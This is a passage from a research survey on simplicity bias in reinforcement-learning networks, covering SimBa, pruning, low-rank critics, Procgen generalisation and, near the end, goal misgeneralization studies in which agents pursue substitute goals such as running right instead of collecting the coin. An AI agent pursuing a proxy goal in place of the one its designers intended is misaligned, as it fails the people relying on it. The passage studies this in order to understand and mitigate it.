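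Finally, the score describes untrained networks, and the link between complexity before and after training may be weaker in agents than in the supervised studies that Lee and colleagues rely on. Marty and colleagues describe simplicity bias as dependent on the data rather than fixed for a given learner, and an agent's data changes during training, as its replay buffer starts empty and may grow to a million steps. Measuring the bias is difficult even with fixed data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that it remains a challenge in large models and that tasks differ in how much of the bias they need.

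An architecture also has the same score on every task, so the score can't explain why BRO beat SimBa on five of the seven DMC-Hard tasks and lost badly on Dog Run.

### Random pruning

Changing a network and observing whether its score and return change together gives better evidence than comparing existing designs. Ma and colleagues did this with SimBa by randomly deleting connections, which stayed at zero throughout training. Larger layers lost a greater share of their connections. A layer with four times as many inputs and four times as many outputs kept a quarter of the share that the original layer kept.

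Unpruned networks did best at about 17 million parameters, while pruning made networks of about 109 million useful. Removing 90% of the connections from a network of 109 million leaves about 11 million, fewer than the best unpruned network has. In another comparison, the researchers gave larger, sparser networks the same number of trainable connections as the best unpruned network. The larger networks did better, so the gain doesn't come from having more weights to train.

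The simplicity score rose with pruning, but so did several signs of healthier training:

| Measure | Effect of pruning a large SimBa network |
|---|---|
| Simplicity score before training | Rises by 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Rank of the critic's features | Rises towards its maximum of 256 |
| Dormant units in the critic | Stay few instead of increasing |
| Size of the critic's gradients | Stays steady instead of collapsing |
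| Size of the weights | Similar to or below that of a small unpruned network with as many trainable weights |
| Similarity of gradients from different examples | About the same before training, much weaker afterwards |

Ma and colleagues present all these changes as benefits of sparsity, and don't claim that simplicity alone explains the higher returns.

When several measures change together, their correlations with the return can't show which of them affects it. If each measure changes linearly with pruning, they all have the same correlation with the return, apart from its sign, even if some have no effect on it. Adding more levels of pruning wouldn't help. Simplicity could also affect the return indirectly, if simpler functions cause less interference between updates and less interference raises the return. Separating these possibilities requires cases where the measures move in different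 directions.

The study contains one such case. Resetting a network draws new weights from the same distribution, so it leaves the simplicity score unchanged. Resets still significantly raised the returns of large unpruned networks, but didn't help large pruned ones. At least part of the unpruned networks' problem therefore developed during training. They could have learned an overly complex function, which the score doesn't measure.

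Networks of the default size may provide another counterexample to the simplicity explanation. Heavy pruning lowered their returns. Teney and colleagues found that width doesn't affect complexity, which suggests that pruning also raised these networks' simplicity scores. If it did, the score and the return moved in opposite directions. A defender of the simplicity explanation can answer that the pruned networks had too few weights left, and that a stronger bias should help only when a network has capacity to spare.

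Ma and colleagues also tested agents that learn from each step once and then discard it. They compared permanent pruning with a method that sets most weights to zero at the start but lets training change them. With the same pattern of zeros, both methods give the same untrained function and so the same simplicity score. Both helped the agents learn from fewer steps. This suggests the starting point has some influence, though a sparse start could also help by reducing interference early in training.

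### Complexity in trained critics

Measuring trained critics avoids the assumption that they keep the complexity they started with. Garbers (2026), in *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, tracks a measure based on the singular values $\sigma_i$ of each weight matrix, which describe how far the matrix stretches its input in different directions:

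$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the matrix stretches many directions about equally and low when it stretches a few much more than the rest. Four equal singular values give 1.39, while values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.17. Garbers averages $H$ over the critic's layers.

This entropy measures the critic's weights, not the function the critic computes. The identity matrix has the highest possible entropy for its size, yet it passes its input on unchanged, which is about as simple as a function can be. Conversely, a low-entropy matrix can be part of a jagged function if later layers introduce many ReLU kinks along the one direction it keeps.

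Garbers compared entropy with return in 360 runs of PPO and TD3 (an actor-critic algorithm that builds on DDPG) on a pendulum task and Half-Cheetah. In the TD3 runs, lower entropy was associated with higher returns, with rank correlations of −0.67 and −0.65. The PPO correlations were only 0.03 and −0.21. The runs also differed in initial weights, weight decay and learning rate, any of which could have affected both entropy and return, so Garbers treats the results as descriptive, not causal.

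The study's intervention adds an entropy penalty to the critic's loss. With TD3 on the pendulum, the strongest penalty reduced entropy from 2.23 to 1.76. The average return stayed at −1,334, with an identical spread, at every penalty strength, which suggests that these agents had not yet begun to act on what their critics had learned. On the Half-Cheetah, a weak penalty raised TD3's return from −789 to −712, but that comparison uses two seeds, and the −789 has a standard error of 235. Capable agents score around 10,000 or more on this task, so the experiment provides little evidence about critics in agents that have learned to run. It does show that a penalty can reduce this form of complexity during training.

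Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, limit how a critic can change instead of penalising its complexity. They freeze each large weight matrix $W_0$ at its random starting value and train only a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 256 × 256 matrix and the rank is 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so training adjusts 512 numbers instead of 65,536. The network still uses all of $W_0$ to compute its output.

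They tested these critics in agents with SimbaV2's network and in BRC, a later agent built on BRO's network. On DMC-Hard and a set of simulated robot tasks, the low-rank critics beat or roughly matched the best alternative on most tasks, over five seeds. The low-rank critics also mostly beat randomly pruned critics with similar numbers of trainable weights. Training the whole critic for the first quarter or half of the run and then switching to low-rank updates gave no consistent improvement, so training the whole critic early on doesn't seem necessary.

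A small experiment in the same study suggests why the restriction helps. The environment is a chain of 15 states with two actions, and its correct values are easy to calculate. When the critic trained on the correct values, the unrestricted network had the lowest error. When it trained on its own estimates, using 500 recorded steps from an agent that acted at random, the rank-1 critic did best. Both kinds of critic started with the same function and therefore the same simplicity score, so the score couldn't have predicted the difference.

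This result is consistent with both the stability explanation and the simplicity explanation. The benefit appeared only with moving targets, as the stability explanation predicts. But the first condition trained on all 30 combinations of state and action, so there were no unseen combinations where a preference for simple functions could help. The second condition had limited and unrepresentative data as well as moving targets. Restricting the critic may have kept it from fitting quirks of those data, a benefit that the simplicity explanation also predicts.

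Zhuang and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, which they tested by measuring the critic's error on recorded steps kept out of training. On Dog Run, the low-rank critic had the lowest error and the highest return. On a task where a humanoid robot walks over rough ground, it again had the highest return but not the lowest error. The error is also a weak test of overfitting because it compares the critic's predictions with targets built from its own estimates, so it can be low even when the critic is wrong about the return.

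### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To test the simplicity explanation, researchers need to change a critic's bias without also making its training more or less stable. The constant $\alpha$ that Teney and colleagues put in front of each activation is a promising way to do this. In a SimBa block it would give

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + W_2\,\phi\!\left(\alpha W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(x^l)\right)$$

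The activation would need to be a function such as tanh, because with a ReLU the constant would only enlarge the correction. Another option is the learned activation functions from the later study by Teney and colleagues, which can favour functions of different complexity.

Changing $\alpha$ would also change the gradients, so the experimenters would have to adjust the learning rate to keep the effective learning rate the same at every setting. They would also need to check feature rank, dormant units and weight norms. Fixing the lengths of features and weights, as SimbaV2 does, would make the settings easier to match.

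Perfect matching is impossible, though, because in the kernel picture the same matrix $K$ determines both which functions a critic is biased toward and how much an update at one state changes the estimated value of the next state. Changing the bias therefore also changes the feedback between an estimate and its target. The experiment could address this with the fixed-target test proposed earlier for SimBa and an MLP. Each critic would train once on fixed, accurate values and once on its own estimates.

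Every critic should train on the same recorded experience, so that none gets better data because its agent acts better. The researchers could then repeat the comparison with live agents to test whether more accurate critics lead to higher returns.

They would also have to measure what the critics learned in the region of states that agents visit. One way is to take three states from a shared pool of experience, evaluate the critic on the plane through them, and calculate its Fourier complexity after subtracting the average and correcting the edges. The three states should be close together, because some points between two real poses may be physically impossible. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates a network with polynomials and takes the distribution of its inputs into account.

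Judging a critic's accuracy would take a separate test from measuring its complexity. Garbers's method would work here, which runs the current policy from sampled states and compares the actual returns with the critic's estimates. It could show whether a simple critic is accurate or is simple because it gives similar values to neighbouring states whose true values differ. Testing several values of $\alpha$ on each task would also show whether the most accurate critics are always the simplest or whether, as Yang and colleagues' argument implies, some tasks need more complex critics.

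## Whether a stronger bias helps agents in environments they have not seen

Lee and colleagues conclude that SimBa's networks converge to simpler functions that generalise. Almost all the returns used to support this conclusion, and the rival explanations, come from the environments the agents trained in, where an agent can earn a high return by memorising what to do.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, showed how misleading such returns can be. They trained agents on video games with a fixed sequence of levels, where completing a level led to the next one and failing ended the run. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers drew the levels at random, the agents' scores showed they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

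### What SimBa's benchmarks test

Lee and colleagues describe no held-out environments for any of SimBa's four benchmarks. On DMC and HumanoidBench, they tested each agent on the task it was trained on.

MyoSuite has slightly more variety. Its ten tasks are five hand movements, each in a version with a fixed goal and a version with random goals. With fixed goals, SimBa succeeds 94% of the time on average and plain SAC 86%. With random goals, the averages are 55% and 35%. SimBa's lead is larger with random goals, but four fifths of it comes from a single task, Reach Hard. The agents also trained on random goals, so the test doesn't include any kind of goal that was new to them.

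Craftax comes closest to testing agents in new environments. *CrafText Benchmark* (2025) describes Craftax's worlds as procedurally generated, meaning that a program builds each one from a random seed. An agent that trains for a billion steps presumably meets many worlds and can't rely on memorising one, so SimBa's faster progress there is some evidence that it learns rules that work across worlds. But Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that faster learning from an endless supply of levels doesn't always mean better generalisation from a limited one. Training PPO with and without SimBa on 500 fixed worlds, then scoring both on other worlds, would test this directly. In the existing runs, Lee and colleagues changed both the actor and the critic, and measured simplicity only in untrained networks.

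### Measuring the gap with generated levels

Cobbe and colleagues designed the game CoinRun to measure the generalisation gap. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles, and earns a fixed reward for collecting a coin, which is always at the far right. It is therefore impossible to tell from the score whether an agent is looking for the coin or just running right.

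The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also on an unlimited supply, of which an agent saw about two million. They then tested the agents on new levels without further training. They compared two networks, Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and has residual connections. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five seeds.

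| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: unseen | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 training levels, IMPALA-CNN leads by 9.7 points on unseen levels but by only 1.3 on training levels, so most of its advantage is a smaller generalisation gap. With 16,000 training levels, neither network has much of a gap, and IMPALA-CNN leads by 10.2 points on unseen levels and 8.8 on training levels mainly because it is better at the game.

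With 100 levels, the networks perform equally well. If IMPALA-CNN generalised better because of a stronger preference for simple rules, that preference should help most when data are scarce. The equal performance doesn't rule this explanation out, because with so few levels a set of memorised routes may be simpler than any general rule. Marty and colleagues' compression account predicts that a learner will switch to the general rule once it has enough data.

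Cobbe and colleagues did not measure simplicity, and the two networks differ in depth as well as in residual connections. PPO agents for these games usually use shared convolutional layers for the actor and the critic, so switching networks changes both. A larger network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels (the separate filters in each layer), did better still.

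Changes other than the architecture also improved scores on unseen levels, including penalising large weights, masking random parts of the image and adding batch normalisation. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of these. Random actions expose the agent to more varied situations, which suggests that the variety of the data matters at least as much as a constraint on the network.

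Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents in randomly generated mazes, where the agent sees only the cells around it. They gave these agents memory by adding an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. After training on 8,000 mazes, the agents solved 98.5% of the training mazes but only 83.3% of new ones. The gap fell below one percentage point at 64,000 mazes, while IMPALA-CNN reached that point on CoinRun with 8,000 levels. The tasks differ, so this comparison can't show that the LSTM caused the extra overfitting. The researchers left open whether another recurrent design would generalise better.

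### From wider networks to pooling

Procgen extended this method to 16 games, including CoinRun. The 200-level test described earlier uses the easy setting and 25 million steps. At the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. To average over games with different scoring systems, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return $R$:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

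where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are approximate limits for that game. If a game's limits are 5 and 10, a return of 8 becomes 0.6. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

Cobbe and colleagues then gave IMPALA-CNN two and four times as many channels, which multiplies the number of parameters by about 4 and 16. The larger networks learned faster and did better on unseen levels, while Nature-CNN hardly learned. The study did not measure simplicity. Teney and colleagues found that width had no effect on the complexity of random networks, so a stronger bias before training is unlikely to explain the benefit of width. Peleg and Hein found that SGD reached larger margins in wider networks, which fits this benefit better, but they studied image classification.

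Jesson and Jiang (2024) obtained further gains in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* by modifying VSOP, an algorithm designed to explore well. They gave the agent the last eight images instead of one and used 3D convolutions, whose filters span time as well as the two dimensions of the image. A larger version, with 16 images and twice as many channels, had an optimality gap (average shortfall from the target score) of 0.36 on unseen levels at the easy setting, compared with 0.58 for plain VSOP.

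One image doesn't show which way an object is moving, so the extra images could help by supplying missing information. That benefit would be unrelated to simplicity, which Jesson and Jiang did not measure. They also increased both the number of images and the width in the larger version, so the effect of each is unknown.

The same 3D network did not help PPO and made it worse in some games. If the network generalised better only because of its built-in bias, both algorithms should have benefited. Jesson and Jiang suggest that PPO collects too little new information to make use of a larger network, so the network memorises repetitive data. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the benefit of random actions in CoinRun.

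*Impoola* (2025) reports gains from adding average pooling to IMPALA-CNN. Average pooling replaces a filter's outputs at different positions with their mean. The result depends less on where an object appears on the screen, which should help when a new level puts familiar objects in different places. With PPO, the largest pooled network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the ordinary one, with 35% fewer parameters. At the easy setting, the ordinary network was only slightly behind on training levels, so pooling mostly narrowed the gap between training and unseen levels. At the hard setting, the pooled network did better on both training and unseen levels.

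Pooling also improved DQN, which has no separate actor and trains its network only to learn values by temporal differences. This makes it the most relevant Procgen result for critics. Pooling favours one particular kind of function, one that ignores exact positions. One could call such a function simpler, but that is an inference from the design. Pooling would hurt in a game where the agent needs to know exactly where an object is.

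### Irrelevant features that track progress

In generated games, new levels differ in layout, appearance and difficulty at once. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) isolated one cause of the gap between training and test performance by changing what the agent observes while keeping the task the same.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents can overfit to irrelevant details of the image in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where they earn reward for moving right. Maps of which parts of the image influenced an agent's decisions highlighted the timer and the clouds, which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target score on the training levels. Hiding the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from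 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN.

To reproduce this in a controlled way, Song and colleagues take the true state $s$ of a task and show the agent a longer list of numbers:

$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c \\ W_j \end{bmatrix} s$$

The matrix $W_c$, the physics and the rewards are the same in every level, while $W_j$ is drawn at random for level $j$. Both parts of the observation contain information about the state, so the agent can use either during training, but a rule based on $W_j$ fails in a new level. By contrast, the random noise in the tests of periodic activations carried no useful information.

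A one-dimensional version shows why gradient descent falls for these features. Let the state be a single number $s$ and the cost of action $a$ be $\frac{1}{2}(s+a)^2$, so that the best action is $-s$. The agent observes $s$ and a list $u_j s$, where $u_j$ has length 1 and points in a different direction in each level. A linear policy with weights $p$ and $v$ then chooses

$$a = (p + v\cdot u_j)\,s$$

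Setting $p=-1$ and $v=0$ works in every level. But any weights with $p + v\cdot u_j = -1$ for all the training levels have no training cost either. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that satisfy these conditions. With $m$ training levels whose directions are at right angles, those weights are

$$p = -\frac{m}{m+1}, \qquad v = -\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j$$

In a new level whose direction is at right angles to all of these, the irrelevant part contributes nothing, so the agent makes only $m/(m+1)$ of the correct move, which is half after one training level and 91% after ten. Song and colleagues prove for a similar one-step problem that gradient descent can't remove the irrelevant part.

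### A preference for simple policies or something else

Song and colleagues next studied the linear-quadratic regulator, a many-step control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The agent's policy is a matrix, and there is no critic. By default, its observation has 100 relevant numbers and 1,000 irrelevant ones. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant numbers. Replacing the matrix with a product of several matrices reduced the gap, even though the product is still linear and can't represent anything new. Widening the layers of a two-layer policy also helped. The trained policies had smaller norms (smaller weights overall), which Song and colleagues take as a sign that extra layers and width favour "simpler" policies.

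Small weights are not the same as simplicity in the sense used for SimBa, because Fourier complexity doesn't depend on a function's overall size. In the one-dimensional example, the policy that generalises perfectly is easier to describe than the one that overfits, but has larger weights. Song and colleagues checked for another kind of simplicity, low rank, and found that extra layers did not produce it. Formulas that use norms to predict generalisation in supervised learning also had very little predictive power here. Part of the smaller norm may come from the initial weights, because each added layer starts at half scale and so makes the initial policy smaller.

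For nonlinear policies, they added irrelevant numbers to standard control tasks and trained PPO agents on ten levels each. They varied the actor's network but did not measure its simplicity. Wider and deeper networks often generalised better, but the effect depended on the task and the activation. Extra tanh layers helped on a pole-balancing task, and extra width helped a ReLU network on a swimming task. Residual connections stabilised training in deep ReLU networks and improved their generalisation.

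Tanh consistently generalised better than ReLU in these tests. A simplicity bias in the untrained network doesn't easily explain this, because depth makes random tanh networks more complex but not random ReLU networks. Tanh networks with small weights can also be simple, so the conflict isn't decisive, but it shows the risk of inferring simplicity from a smaller generalisation gap.

Experiments with convolutional networks gave stronger evidence of some bias against memorising. Song and colleagues turned each task's state into an image, half of it relevant and half irrelevant. On unseen levels, IMPALA-CNN beat Nature-CNN, and a larger IMPALA network beat both, the same order as on CoinRun. They then gave the networks only the irrelevant half, so the networks could do well only by memorising the training levels. On a linear-quadratic task, Nature-CNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and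 IMPALA-CNN could memorise 2 but not 5. The larger IMPALA network, which had the most parameters, couldn't memorise even 2.

A preference for simple functions could produce this order, since decoding each level's images separately requires a complicated rule. But the larger networks may just have been harder to train on this task. The result also differs from what Zhang and colleagues found with random labels, where the network that generalised well could memorise perfectly. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' terms, the larger IMPALA network behaved as if it had a restriction bias rather than just a preference, at least under this training method.

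Song and colleagues also trained several image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels, where the maximum score is 10. All scored at least 9 in training. On unseen levels, AlexNet and the VGG networks, older designs without residual connections, scored about 3. Residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5. Inception-v4, which also has no residual connections, scored 6.0. Networks therefore did not need residual connections to generalise relatively well here, and tripling the depth of a residual network did not raise its score on unseen levels.

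In a further CoinRun test, wider and deeper MLPs did better, but the researchers trained them on unlimited levels. There was no fixed training set to overfit, so the result can't show that these networks had a smaller generalization gap. Song and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their findings extend to agents that learn from stored experience, as SAC does. So even if the linear and PPO results hold up, the effect on unseen environments is still an open question for SimBa's main results.

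### Separate modules for state, value and action

An architecture can also help by matching the structure of the task. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) tested this idea with reinforcement learning agents on a naturalistic navigation task. The best of the architectures compared largely separated representing the state, estimating its value and choosing an action. Agents with this modular architecture learned more efficiently, generalised better and behaved more like macaques than those with less specialised modules.

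The study changes how the actor and the critic divide the work, and its hypothesis is about specialisation, not simplicity. A modular network isn't necessarily simpler than a shared one, and any claim that these agents learned simpler functions would be an inference.

Separating the actor from the critic could improve generalisation by keeping details of individual levels away from the actor. In CoinRun, for example, a good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. With the study's $\gamma$ of 0.999 and a reward of 1, the starting position is worth about 0.95 in the shortest levels and 0.61 in the longest. If the starting screens look alike, the critic can predict this difference only by recognising the level, although the best first move may be the same in both. When the actor and the critic share layers, training the critic can fill those layers with details of individual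 levels, and the actor may come to depend on them. SAC with SimBa already uses separate networks for the actor and the critic, so it would have this protection with or without a stronger simplicity bias.

Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that dividing a network into modules generally didn't ensure that each would specialise unless the separation was extreme. A designer who wants one module to represent the state and another to estimate value therefore has to check what each has learned, for instance by testing how well the state can be predicted from each module's activations.

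## Which rule an agent learns when several fit its reward

In CoinRun, an agent can do well even on unseen levels without looking for the coin. When two rules earn the same reward in training, the agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns. A bias towards simple functions favours the simpler rule, even if the designer wanted the other one.

Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. If two functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ both fit the training data $S$ perfectly, the data can't separate them, and only the prior matters:

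$$\frac{P(f_1 \mid S)}{P(f_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(f_1)}{P(f_2)}$$

More data of the same kind doesn't change this ratio. If the prior falls as $2^{-aK}$ with complexity $K$, and $f_1$ is 10 bits simpler than $f_2$, the odds in favour of $f_1$ are 32 to 1 when $a = 0.5$ and 1,024 to 1 when $a = 1$. Raising $a$ strengthens the bias towards $f_1$, which helps if the designer wanted that rule but hurts if they wanted $f_2$.

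### Networks that ignore the complex cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used the threshold and slab experiments mentioned earlier to measure how completely networks neglect the more complex of two useful cues. Each example belonged to one of two classes and had 50 features, any one of which was enough to identify the class. The simple feature needed one threshold, because its values were positive for one class and negative for the other. Each of the other 49 had a range divided into five slabs that alternated between the classes, so a correct rule needed four linear pieces. Shah and colleagues measured complexity by this number of pieces, so they had defined "simple" before training any networks.

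To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers replaced a feature's values with values from other, randomly chosen examples, which breaks the feature's connection with the label. They then measured how well the network's scores separated the two classes using the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the simple feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, while randomising all the complex features left it at 1.00. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. A network with 2,000 hidden units still ignored the complex features when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy once the simple one was removed.

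The same thing happened with images. Each picture in one class showed a handwritten zero above a car, and each picture in the other showed a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue. The four also included ResNet50, which has residual connections, while GoogLeNet does not. If a network without residual connections already relies only on the simple cue, a stronger simplicity bias can't make it rely on that cue any more.

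In a further test, the simple feature was unrelated to the class in a tenth of the examples, so the best rule using it alone was right 95% of the time. The complex features, now with seven slabs each, always predicted the class correctly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, so they had apparently memorised most of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a feature that explained all of them.

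This result shows a stronger bias than a tie-break would, because the network learned the simple rule even though it was worse. The result also fits poorly with Marty and colleagues' compression account, in which a learner stops using an unreliable shortcut once it has enough data, because there was enough data here to learn the complex features perfectly on their own. Perhaps gradient descent learned the simple feature so early that too little error remained for it to learn the others.

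### How much bias is best

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues varied the strength of the bias in a similar conflict. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour. The label was a number between 0 and 1 that rose with both the digit's value and the colour's intensity, so either cue was enough to predict it in training. In one test set only the colour still matched the label, and in the other only the digit did. The researchers used two-layer networks and adjusted their preferred complexity with a constant in front of each activation.

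The networks relied on colour and ignored the digit when the constant was small, which gives a strong simplicity bias. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate value and fell as the constant grew further, because a network with too weak a bias learns a function too irregular to recognise new digits. The fall was steepest for networks with sine activations, whose complexity also rose fastest. Weakening the bias is therefore only a partial remedy for shortcuts, and a designer would have to know roughly how complex the intended rule is.

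The best level of simplicity bias also depends on what changes after training. Chang and colleagues studied CLIP, OpenAI's pretrained model for matching images with text. They replaced the ReLUs in its ResNet-50 version with smoother functions, which made it less sensitive to fine detail, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR10. Strengthening the bias in this way raised accuracy on CIFAR10.1, a shifted version of the test set, from 90.2% to 92.3%. But it lowered accuracy under one standard attack, which makes small changes to the pixels to cause errors, from 41.2% to 26.6%. On wildlife photographs, a milder change to the model worked best.

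Shah and colleagues argued that an extreme simplicity bias makes networks vulnerable both to such attacks and to changes in the data. Chang's results support this for most attacks but not for shifted data, probably because Shah's tests destroyed the simple cue, whereas the broad shapes that a simple function uses are still informative in CIFAR10.1.

For a vision transformer, Chang and colleagues instead changed the simplicity bias by adjusting the scale in each layer normalisation. Raising the scale weakened the bias and gave the best average result on the wildlife photographs. Layer normalisation can therefore shift a trained network towards simple or complex functions, depending on its scale.

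### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues created the same kind of conflict for agents. They trained PPO agents on modified Procgen games, usually for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and then changed the levels so that two possible goals required different behavior.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
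|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin in a random place | Ran to the far right, usually passing the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

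The agents stayed competent in the changed levels. In CoinRun, they weren't completely indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by accident, and their agents collected it somewhat more often than that.

The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and whether the coin was there made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it ran through in all 114 cases, even though the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

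Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. But the two networks shared their convolutional layers, and their different tasks could also explain the result. In CoinRun, the critic's target depends on the distance to the end of the level, while the actor's best next move is usually to the right. Under either explanation, making the critic's functions simpler wouldn't necessarily change the goal the actor learns.

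### Whether simplicity explains the choice

Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why an agent might learn a substitute goal. The substitute may depend on features that are simpler or that the network otherwise favours, or it may be denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often. They did not measure how complex any of the rules were, so their experiments can't separate these reasons.

Running right seems simpler than finding a coin, and a policy that gives nearly the same output for every image would have low Fourier complexity. But an agent also has to run right to reach the coin. A successful run contains dozens or hundreds of moves to the right and only one contact with the coin, so PPO reinforces moving right far more often than it reinforces any response to the coin's appearance. Early in training, an agent that happens to drift right also finds more coins, which gives it more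 data in which moving right is rewarded.

In the game with keys, frequency explains the result at least as well as simplicity. With 5 keys and 10 chests, the agent can open only 5 chests and should collect every key. With 10 keys and 5 chests, it needs only half the keys. The habit of collecting keys isn't obviously simpler than the intended rule, since the agent still has to find and open chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because keys gave it something to achieve more often than chests did.

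An agent may have gone to the yellow gem because it couldn't see the line, which would weaken what looks like the clearest case for simplicity. Colour is directly present in the pixels, while a network has to work out shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, that shrinking the game's image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

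Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, even though its colour was just as wrong. This happens because an agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. If it uses the green grid, it can't see a red line on a black background, so it sees only the gem. It can see both a yellow gem and a green line, and it tends to choose the line because the shape is familiar.

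To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured whether each agent preferred a red or a green line. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the gem to the red line. The rest is unexplained, and a few agents behaved in ways that no others did. Only one of 512 agents that had learned to find a white line was both highly capable and strongly drawn to a white gem over a yellow line.

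Simplicity can't explain the choice between red and green, because detecting a line in one grid is exactly as complex as detecting it in the other, apart from any difference in the backgrounds and walls. The choice varied with the random seed, which determined both the initial weights and the training levels. Simplicity may still explain why agents tend to use a single grid instead of combining several cues.

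Shah and colleagues could predict what a network would learn because they had defined simplicity in advance. In the agent experiments, people call a goal simpler after seeing that the agent learned it. To predict which goal an agent will learn, one could train a separate network to imitate each candidate rule on levels where the rules disagree. Simplicity would have some predictive value if the rule learned fastest, or with the lowest measured complexity, were also the one that agents learn from reward. One would also have to compare this prediction with one based on how often each goal coincides with reward.

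Testing the claim about layer normalisation and residual connections requires varying the network and measuring the agent's goal in the same experiment. Langosco and colleagues used one residual network throughout, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied seeds, colours and backgrounds but not the network. Song and colleagues compared many networks on CoinRun, but they measured scores on new levels, not whether the agents were pursuing the coin. Training agents with and without these components and then moving the coin would test the claim. The agents would have to be equally capable, and each design would need many seeds, given how much the maze agents differed.

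### Training that separates the goals

A designer can also avoid relying on the bias by rewarding the goals differently in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. In the maze, by contrast, they placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

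Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a wrong one call for different behavior in 1% of training levels. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.02 of the best average return, it may produce this agent. If the two goals call for different behavior in every level after training, and pursuing the wrong one lowers the return by 0.9 each time, the agent's average loss rises to 0.9.

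Their remedy is to train against the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the return it misses compared with the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

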